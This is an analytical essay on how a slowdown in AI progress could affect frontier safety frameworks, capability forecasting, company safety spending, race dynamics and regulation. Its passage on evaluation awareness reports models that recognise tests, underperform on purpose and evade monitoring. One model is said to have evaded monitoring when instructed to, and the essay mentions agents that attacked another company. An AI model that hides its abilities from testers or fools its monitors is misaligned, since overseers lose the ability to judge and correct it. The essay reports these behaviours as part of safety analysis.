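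The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, similarly called for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Google wanted the tests to give warning before a model came within one such interval of a critical level. It defined effective compute as a measure that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithms and compute. It estimated that a sixfold increase meant a model 2 to 2.5 times larger, which fits the Chinchilla recipe, in which model size grows with the square root of compute (√6 is about 2.4).

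Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses later versions if they have gained enough ability to undermine the case that their risks are acceptable. The framework sets no fixed multiple for testing, but Google may test more often or move its alarm levels if the pace of progress makes the buffer inadequate.

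Both companies replaced formulas with judgement while AI was still improving quickly. Their rules are now less likely to fail just because a scaling law does. But it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a margin is too small, because the rules no longer specify how large it should be.

### A margin that fits the wrong trend

Suppose a developer considers a time horizon of 100 hours dangerous and tests its models every six months. If horizons double every four months, they grow between tests by a factor of

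2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If they double every twelve months, the factor is

2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4

To cover growth between tests, the developer would set the alarm at about 35 hours in the first case and 71 in the second. But it also needs time to build safeguards. If that takes nine months, the margin has to cover 15 months of growth.

| Time for horizons to double | Growth in 15 months | Alarm level | Horizon if a model just below the alarm improves tenfold |
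|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13.5 times | 7.4 hours | 74 hours |
| 12 months | 2.4 times | 42 hours | 420 hours |

Suppose progress slows, the developer raises the alarm level to suit the new trend, and a new method makes models ten times better soon after a test. A model that had tested just below the new alarm level would then be at more than four times the dangerous level, with the safeguards still nine months away. The same jump from just below the old alarm level would have left the model short of the dangerous level.

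The developer would have had a good reason to raise the alarm level. If horizons doubled only once a year, they would take almost four years to grow from 7.4 hours to 100, and few companies would build expensive safeguards that early. Google's current rules allow it to update an alarm level to keep the buffer appropriate if a model sets off the alarm but remains far from a critical level and its risks are acceptable.

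The recent trend shows how much ordinary growth to expect, but not how large a jump might be. A developer therefore needs a separate allowance for jumps and should not reduce it just because ordinary progress has slowed. Testing finished models more often would help little if the whole improvement came in one training run. Tests during the run, which Anthropic's 2023 policy required, could catch it partway.

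A slowdown can also keep a warning threshold from being crossed while the danger it is meant to detect grows. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

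In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that constant or slowing progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It reasoned that whatever was holding progress back might continue to offset the help from AI. But suppose a chip shortage stops compute from growing while AI systems doing research raise the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to ninefold. Effective compute still grows ninefold, as it did before, so the overall pace gives no warning. If the shortage ends and compute triples again the next year, effective compute grows 27-fold. A developer could foresee this only by measuring AI's contribution separately from the overall pace.

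### Predicting particular abilities

Even when error falls smoothly, developers may not know which abilities the next model will have. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On a broad test of language understanding where random guessing scores 25%, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model scored 60%.

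Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, without any sign of them in smaller models. Developers may also overlook abilities a model already has, because nobody has given it the right input. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps come from the way they score the tests. Suppose each answer to an addition problem has three digits, and a model has the same chance of getting each digit right. If that chance rises from 22% to 43% and then 93%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 1% to 8% and then 80%. The model has improved fairly steadily, but a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers makes the improvement look sudden.

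Changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which a different measure removed some jumps, and later work by Zhao and colleagues in which other abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". *Small-Scale Experiments* also concludes that carefully chosen measures reduce the irregularity but can't eliminate it.

A sudden jump in a model's score can matter for safety even if the way the task is scored explains it. A cyberattack with 20 steps may fail if any step fails. A model that completes each step 80% of the time would finish the attack about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it would finish 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. The harm would appear suddenly, although anyone measuring the individual steps could have predicted it. Google DeepMind (2024) described research of this kind, which estimates how close a model is to succeeding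 at a task it still fails. The method can give early warning of dangers that people have already identified and broken into parts.

Since 2025, researchers have found more reasons to doubt forecasts for single tasks. Lourie and colleagues found that only 39% of tasks improved predictably. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two earlier studies, and three showed different trends in the two. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other. The studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. On another test, the models in one study covered such a narrow range of error that a real trend was hard to see.

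The choice of text for measuring error also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models that other researchers had trained on two collections of web text. Both groups of models followed the same curve on a test of everyday reasoning when error was measured on web text, but one group appeared much better when it was measured on computer code. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually make such predictions reliable, as they did for training neural networks. Their results come from only two projects, which might share flaws.

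Forecasts might improve if they used more of the information in a model's errors, since two models can have the same average error while making very different mistakes. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) introduces a neural network that uses the errors on individual tokens and doesn't assume that performance follows any particular curve. Across 66 tasks, it predicted accuracy 44% better on average than a standard kind of scaling law. Such a tool could help during an ordinary slowdown, but it learns from existing models, so it might fail on a new kind of model.

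The effect of a slowdown on predictability depends on its cause. If compute grows more slowly while methods stay the same, old forecasts should work about as well as before, and developers would have more time to check them. A data shortage is worse, because developers would change the training data in response, and the close link between a model's error and its abilities holds only when the data stays the same. A move to a new method could make the old scaling curves useless.

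### What weakens warning even while trends hold

**Tests run out of hard tasks.** METR's time-horizon tests have a 16-hour ceiling, so they would work for the alarm at 7.4 hours in the earlier example but not for the one at 42. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar problem. Its checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour programming tasks, and a model that fell short was safely below the policy's thresholds for automated research. Once Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, tasks this short could no longer provide much evidence that a model was below those thresholds.

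Longer tests take a lot of labor to build, because people have to do the tasks first to time them. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that last 100 hours would take 15,000 hours, or about seven and a half years of full-time work for one person. A slowdown would help by giving testers more time to build new tasks before the models outgrow them.

**Models recognise tests.** Anthropic warned in 2023 that a sufficiently aware model might conceal its abilities in some tests. Its 2026 policy says that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Google now tracks stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) as a separate risk.

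This problem, known as evaluation awareness, can create a false trend. Suppose a model misbehaves 4% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises half of its tests, as GPT-6 Astra roughly did, it misbehaves in 2% of them. If its successor behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 95% of its tests, it misbehaves in only 0.2% of them. The successor appears ten times safer, but it has only become better at recognising tests.

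Tests of ability could similarly mislead people, because a model that deliberately did badly on dangerous tasks would look like one that had stopped improving. Astra succeeded at this when told to evade monitoring, though that doesn't show it would do so unprompted. Its success is a reason to distrust a plateau in tests of dangerous skills when related harmless skills keep improving.

**Models become more capable after release.** Users can find better prompts, give a model new tools, fine-tune it or let it reason for longer. Someone who tested o1 only at its lowest inference setting, for example, would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

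Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for some of this. It judged a model by what it could do after extra work costing up to 1% as much as its training. If a released model turned out to be more dangerous than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and review existing uses. Anthropic expected the sixfold buffer to make withdrawing the model unnecessary in most cases. A participant in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* thought the 2024 revision handled such cases slightly less well.

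By 2025 Anthropic was allowing for improvements in the months after testing, but acknowledged that these were very difficult to estimate. Google now tries to test models with suitable tools and inference compute, and notes that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's own testers do. An old model can therefore become dangerous during a slowdown in training. If developers release fewer new models, they should use some of the time to retest the ones already in use.

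### Direct tests without a trend

Someone could reply that early warning never depended on scaling laws. Testers judge whether a model can help build a biological weapon by giving it relevant tasks, not by looking at its prediction error. They can do this whether or not the model's abilities follow a trend. Anthropic and Google both stopped relying on fixed compute multiples and kept testing, which gives this reply some support.

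Developers detect dangerous abilities by testing models, but a test shows only what a model can do now, with the tools and effort the testers used. It doesn't show how soon to test again or when to start building safeguards. Google, for example, designs its alarm levels to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. To set those levels, it needs some estimate of how fast models are improving, even if the estimate doesn't come from a scaling law.

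A developer could do without forecasts by testing every model before anyone used it and holding back any that lacked the necessary safeguards. This would protect against a sudden jump in capabilities better than any margin based on past growth. But if safeguards took nine months to build, a developer with no warning would have to keep a finished model unused for that long while its competitors continued. Anthropic has already withdrawn its promise to pause even if competitors do not.

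Testing a finished model also comes too late to prevent some dangers. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, so Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger security before the company trained a model at the next safety level. Google's rules require a full assessment at a model's first external release, but staff may use the model before then.

The value of a forecast therefore depends on how long a safeguard takes to prepare. A developer can limit access to a model within days of a worrying test result, so for that safeguard it loses little if trends become unreliable. But Anthropic treats protection against theft by the best-resourced attackers as a research problem that may need unconventional solutions, and a developer that started work on it only after a test showed the need would probably be years too late.

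## Safety spending when returns on AI investment fall

Safeguards that take years to build need steady funding, even when AI companies earn less than they expected. Safety teams bring in little revenue directly, so a company short of money might cut them early. If that happened, a slowdown could reduce the number of safety researchers even as it gave them more time.

Slower scaling would not necessarily reduce revenue. An article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, argues that most businesses have a large backlog of uses for the AI they already have. In a survey it cites, 88% of organisations used AI for at least one business function, but in almost every function fewer than 10% used AI agents. A pause in frontier AI development would give these customers time to catch up.

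Falling prices are a bigger worry. A company can charge more for its best model only while competitors have nothing as good. Open-weight models trail the best models by only about four months, so they could soon catch up if the leading companies stalled. Those companies might then sell more AI and still earn less from it.

### From missed revenue to safety cuts

AI companies have to commit to computing power before they know how much their customers will use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists contracts worth about $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033 and up to $120.5 billion with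 SpaceX. If revenue falls short, the company still owes most of this money and must cut other spending.

Safety spending can fall by a much larger proportion than revenue when most of a company's budget is committed to compute contracts. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and spends 70 on contracted compute, 25 on research and 5 on safety. If revenue falls by a fifth, to 80, the company still owes 70 for compute, so it has to cut 20 from research and safety. If it cuts both by the same proportion, each loses two-thirds of its budget, and safety spending falls from 5 to about 1.7.

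The managers could make other choices:

| How the invented company handles a shortfall of 20 | Research | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shares it evenly between research and safety | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Borrows half and shares the rest evenly | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Protects safety completely | 5 | 5 |
| Cuts safety first | 10 | 0 |

Borrowing lets a company cut less in the first year but adds interest to its fixed payments in later years. Lenders also attach conditions to their loans, called covenants, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. A company that breaks a covenant may have to make spending cuts that the lender demands.

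Shareholders can press for savings too, though their power varies. At Anthropic, a special share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Outside investors therefore can't vote to cut safety research. They can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to keep employees whose pay includes shares.

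The example also leaves out the compute that safety researchers use. If the company cancels a training run, it could lend the chips it has already paid for to its safety team at little extra cost. It might prefer to rent them out, as SpaceX does to Anthropic, but it could struggle to find renters in a slump. Experiments on existing chips might therefore survive a shortfall better than salaries, outside testing and security work, which all need cash.

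### The industry's finances in late 2026

Companies were still increasing spending in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Some of the industry's money comes from investors and lenders. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), Meta was aiming to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and SpaceX had signed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. OpenAI, which has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, according to Bloomberg.

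Investors had begun to doubt that this spending would pay off quickly, and AI shares fell around the world. Higher borrowing costs made them more cautious. The AI100 panel similarly wrote in November that "AI is not yet paying its way". Constantin reports that the panel could not find AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

Anthropic's accounts give the best view of a leading developer's finances, because the company had to publish them before its shares began trading in November. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. But growth was slowing over those months. Revenue grew about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and about 1.5-fold between the second and third, to $17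 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Anthropic's headline loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is a poor measure of whether it can pay its bills, because $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could exchange for shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the half-year, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier.

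Future payments are the larger risk. Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments range from $441 billion (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) to $807 billion (a New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements). IBTimes UK puts the annual payments at $45 billion to $66 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, it would total $68 billion, and these payments would take 66% to 97% of it before salaries.

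Anthropic also has large reserves. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the company expected to raise about $79 billion by selling shares. This money would cover the same commitments for three to four and a half years with no revenue. One bad year would therefore not force Anthropic to cut safety spending, though its managers might still choose to. A developer with more debt or less cash would have less choice about whether to cut.

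### Evidence from airlines, factories and mines

No one has seen what a leading AI developer does with its safety budget in a long slump. Economists have studied how companies' finances affect safety in older industries, with more mixed results than the budget example suggests.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. She also controlled for differences such as route length and for general improvements in safety over time. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

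That estimate is imprecise, but the relation was stronger when Rose compared each airline's better years with its worse ones. This makes it less likely that good management explains both profits and safety. The effect seemed strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at large ones. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely.

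If close inspection is the reason, large AI companies can't expect their size to protect them in the same way, because no comparable agency inspects them. But the size of Rose's effect is a poor guide to AI. Anthropic's operating margin rose from about −184% in the first half of 2025 to −4% a year later, a change more than 20 times as large as the one in her example.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from US workplaces with their parent companies' accounts from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher relative to the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher.

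Companies with more debt may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- A tax break in 2004 gave a windfall to companies with profits abroad.
- The credit crisis that began in 2007 hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due at the time.
- Changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

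The results imply that one standard deviation more cash flow reduces injuries by between 8.4% and 11.9%. The highest figure comes from the credit crisis, but injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before it. The oil test covers only 19 oil companies. Still, the three events are unrelated, so it would be a coincidence if all three estimates were wrong in the same direction.

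Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. They give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies with cash problems often pay their debts "at the expense of softer claims".

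This reasoning applies even more strongly to alignment research. An AI company may never learn whether a research project prevented a disaster, whereas a factory can count its injuries. A factory owner also bears more of the cost of poor safety, through lost production, lawsuits and the higher wages workers want for dangerous jobs, while many of the people an AI system might harm have no dealings with its developer.

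Lenders may make the problem worse. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous when companies broke their loan conditions and creditors pressed them to cut costs. This matters most for AI companies that have borrowed to buy or lease chips.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from US metal mines. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used changes in the world prices of 16 metal commodities, which a single mine can do little to influence. A 1% rise in the price of a mine's metal led to 0.15% more injuries and illnesses per full-time worker and 0.13% more violations of safety rules, whereas higher prices should have made mines safer if money were all that mattered.

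Higher metal prices bring in money for safer equipment, but they also make each hour of production more valuable, so mines lose more revenue when they train workers or slow down. Charles and colleagues separated these two effects by studying companies that owned several mines. When the price rose for a metal that only a sister mine produced, the first mine could receive extra cash without any new reason to hurry, and its injury rate fell.

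AI developers face a similar choice because safety teams compete with products for chips and skilled researchers. Compute used for safety research can't be sold to customers, but it is worth less in a slump, so safety research might get more of it even as its staff budget shrinks. The mining results suggest this effect can outweigh the shortage of cash. But mines also become safer in a slump because people work less intensively, and an AI system doesn't become safer just because its developer has fewer customers.

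Being close to a profit target may also be more dangerous than missing it by a lot. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found, according to The Pump Handle, that companies that barely met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than those that clearly beat or missed them. Managers who are close to a target can reach it with a small saving. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports a similar result for 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. For every 10% that an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, its likelihood of an accident was 7% lower.

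This complicates Rose's finding, since an airline doing much worse than usual was also safer than one close to its goal. For AI, a mild disappointment could therefore put more pressure on safety than a collapse. Anthropic now has to report to public shareholders, so it will face this pressure more often than it did as a private company.

### Promises and pauses at AI companies

The best-known promise to fund AI safety failed while AI investment was booming. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get enough compute. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never supplied the promised amount and had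 repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

OpenAI was growing quickly at the time, so a shortage of revenue probably doesn't explain why it broke its promise. The mining study suggests a better explanation, that other teams wanted the same scarce chips. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised compute would have been a smaller share of its total each year, because the promise covered only a fifth of the compute it had already secured. If the total then grew 2.2-fold a year, that fifth would have been less than 1% of it after four years.

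Other promises depend on what competitors do. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

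These conditions could spread a cut in safety spending from one company to others. If the developer with the least money saves on safeguards and releases a dangerous model, its richer competitors could relax their own rules without breaking them, even though they could still afford the safeguards.

In 2026, though, both companies accepted costly delays. After finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer to improve its security and run more tests. The Associated Press reported that it paused training of its most capable models again in September, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, even as it raced to meet demand.

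A one-month delay could have cost Anthropic up to roughly $2 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, or about 14% a month, so pushing all of that growth back by a month would have lowered third-quarter revenue by about 12%. The true cost would have been smaller because much of the growth came from models already on sale.

The pauses are good evidence that these companies will give up some revenue for safety when a danger is obvious. OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company, so it also had legal and political reasons to act. But both companies had fast-growing revenue and investors eager to give them more money. A company that was losing customers might find even a two-week pause hard to accept.

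Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Anthropic is more cautious in its prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and doesn't intend to slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself, which gives it a commercial reason to protect capabilities research in a slump.

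### What a smaller prize does to a race

Lower returns might make companies less tempted to take risks, because they would have less to gain from being first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a formal model to show when this would happen. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

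A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the extra risk costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

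s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, μ of 1 and e of 0.5, each team chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The model always sets the value of winning at 1, so a smaller prize has to enter through enmity. In terms of what each outcome is worth to a team,

e = (own success − rival's success) / (own success − disaster)

The following payoffs are invented, with five teams and μ of 1:

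| Situation | Own success | Rival's success | Disaster | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 60 | 10 | −40 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Smaller prize | 35 | 10 | −40 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Smaller prize, and losing means bankruptcy | 35 | −15 | −40 | 0.67 | 0.3 | 70% |

A smaller prize makes the race safer if the losing company can stay in business, but if losing would ruin the company, the race can become more dangerous than it was during the boom. The worst case is a company whose owners would lose everything whether a rival succeeds or a disaster happens. Both outcomes are equally bad for them, so e is 1 however small the prize, and the chance of disaster reaches 80%.

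A stall could also change the number of teams and μ. If two of the five teams failed or merged with others, the chance of disaster in the boom row would fall from 60% to 33%. But if the leaders hit a technical limit and the others caught up, the teams' capabilities would be closer together, which means a lower μ. Halving μ would raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, because a small cut to safety could then decide who wins.

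The model has a single race, gives every team the same enmity and assumes that safety work always slows a team down, so its percentages are not forecasts. It is more useful for showing which companies to worry about. A diversified company such as Google could lose the race and still have a profitable business, while a company that sells only AI and has large debts might not survive.

### What could protect safety budgets

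Weaker returns would reduce spending on capabilities too. In the budget example, sharing the cuts evenly reduces research spending by 16.7 and safety spending by only 3.3. If less research means fewer new models, the safety team would have fewer to test. Safety also costs relatively little in the example, so a company could protect it by cutting research to 5 instead of 8.3.

Customers may also pay for some kinds of safety. A business won't trust an agent with its accounts if the agent deletes files or ignores instructions. Once models stop improving quickly, reliability may become one of the main ways developers compete. Rose notes that a safer airline may pay lower insurance premiums and wages and charge higher fares, and that insurers have strong reasons to monitor safety. Insurers could similarly charge AI developers or their customers more if the developers can't show that their systems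 are under control.

This works best for failures that buyers and insurers can see. Rose warns that an airline may spend too little on safety if it knows more about its safety than anyone else does. Ian Savage, a transport economist, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important part of what they sell, and he blames market failures.

Buyers of AI can tell whether an agent finishes its work, but not whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. An insurer with no record of past disasters would also struggle to put a price on preventing one. Companies will therefore have stronger commercial reasons to keep paying for reliability than for research into rare, catastrophic failures. Charities and governments could replace some of the funding that research loses.

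### Whether the level or the ratio matters

After the even cut in the budget example, safety still receives one unit for every five spent on research. Someone who looked only at this ratio would miss that the safety team had lost two-thirds of its money.

A more useful measure is how much safety work people can finish before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose those systems are three years away and the company spends 5 units a year on safety, or 15 in total. A slowdown that halves the pace of progress gives the company six years. The total doubles to 30 if it keeps spending 5 a year, and still rises to about 20 if it cuts spending to 3.3. If it cuts spending to 1.7, the total falls to about 10, and the slowdown leaves the world less prepared.

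As with automated safety experiments, the slowdown helps only if yearly safety effort falls by a smaller proportion than the pace of progress. Keeping the ratio of safety spending to research spending constant doesn't guarantee this, because research staff are only one source of progress. The company in the example loses two-thirds of its research budget but keeps all of its contracted compute, and AI systems running on those chips might do some of the research that people did before. If both budgets fall by two-thirds and progress slows by half, the ratio stays the same, but the company does a third less safety work for the same amount of progress.

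For research that applies to many models, such as finding out why training produces deception, the absolute amount spent matters most, because the work costs about the same even if a company spends ten times as much on capabilities. Steady funding also matters, because experienced researchers who leave in a bad year may not come back. Protection against theft requires a minimum level of spending, since a thief needs only one weakness.

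Ratios are more useful for work that grows with the number of models or users. A company that releases half as many models can spend half as much on testing and still examine each one as carefully. But monitoring has to keep up with use, which could keep growing after models stop improving. A company that cut monitoring in line with its research budget would then watch a smaller share of what its systems do.

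## Public concern, regulation and independent funding after a slowdown

During a slowdown, legislators and donors would change their plans, as AI companies would. Legislators pass AI laws partly because the danger seems urgent. Much of the research that checks companies' claims depends on donors, many of whom are rich because of technology shares.

### Why a plateau could breed complacency

Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a plateau would weaken regulation. With few new abilities or harms in the news, politicians would lose interest in AI rules, and companies would press them to remove any rules that might be slowing progress. People might also take the plateau as proof that earlier warnings were false and stop trusting the advocates who gave them.

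Leicht adds that AI could spread much faster after a plateau than before it. Flaws in early chatbots did little damage because few people relied on them. By the end of a plateau, businesses would have built AI into their systems and customers would be used to it, so a much stronger model could come into wide use before anyone found its weaknesses.

A plateau would refute only some warnings about AI. A forecast that dangerous AI will arrive by 2027 is wrong if it hasn't arrived by 2028, but the claim that such AI would be hard to control doesn't depend on the date. Politicians may not separate the two claims, since the same people often make both.

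Laws already in force would probably survive any complacency that follows a slowdown. AI Impacts notes that legislatures have more reason to pass laws than to repeal them, that few laws expire automatically, and that the coalition behind a law usually outlasts the vote. Complacency is more likely to block bills that haven't yet passed and to shrink regulators' budgets, which need regular renewal.

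### The reaction to GPT-5

The disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 is a partial test. The system that routed each question to a version of the model malfunctioned at launch, and users complained about tight limits and a colder personality. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* also attributed the disappointment to the name, because people expected a new number to mean a much bigger model, and GPT-5 wasn't much bigger.

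Within days, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In the longer text reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that the warnings had assumed one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other. Sacks acknowledged strong progress and said the situation could change, so he was rejecting a sudden takeoff more than announcing a plateau. His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong".

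Some commentators agreed. Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, presented the backlash as vindication for Gary Marcus, and Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* described "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers". But disappointment did not always lead to calls for less regulation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* warned that executives who sell investors a vision they know they cannot achieve may be close to committing securities fraud.

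People working on AI safety worried mainly about policymakers in Washington. Transformer warned that officials like Sacks could have "a false sense of security". Mowshowitz's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* quotes Dave Kasten, a policy expert, who said many people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. The belief that AI had stalled had clearly spread, even though GPT-5 was in line with METR's existing trend.

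Policy changes that resulted are much harder to find. The Financial Times quoted analysts who said Washington had stopped worrying about human-level AI and turned to selling American chips and models. Mowshowitz replied that the administration had adopted that priority months earlier. Less than eight weeks after the launch, California's governor signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, although an industry group had urged him to oppose it.

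Governments had also begun to lose interest in catastrophic risk while models were improving quickly. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that policymakers had turned their attention away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A plateau might strengthen this trend, but it would not be the only cause.

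### What 2026 did to those judgements

Models kept improving about as fast as before over the following year, which contradicted the claim that AI had stalled. Sacks's argument about self-improvement also looks weaker now that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI-assisted research. His point about competition has held up better, since open-weight models remain close behind the best closed ones.

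Public concern also persisted. In February 2026, a sceptical article in RealClearWorld (2026) complained that "everyone is talking about AI risk" and that there were three bestselling books on it. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

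Fortune (2026) compares this with the 6.1 million views of Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024. The difference is large, but views don't measure agreement, and they vary widely from post to post. Another Anthropic researcher's resignation letter, in February 2026, got only about a million views in its first two days.

The GPT-5 episode shows that a disappointing model can change opinion in Washington within days, and that the change can reverse. It can't show how years without progress would affect opinion. Better models and serious incidents revived concern in 2026, and there might be fewer of both during a real plateau.

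### Two earlier collapses

AI has lost much of its funding twice before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its supporters promised, and the council stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. In the United States, Congress had begun requiring military research to serve a specific military purpose. DARPA, the military's research agency, cut its open-ended support for AI and declined to extend a large programme on speech recognition.

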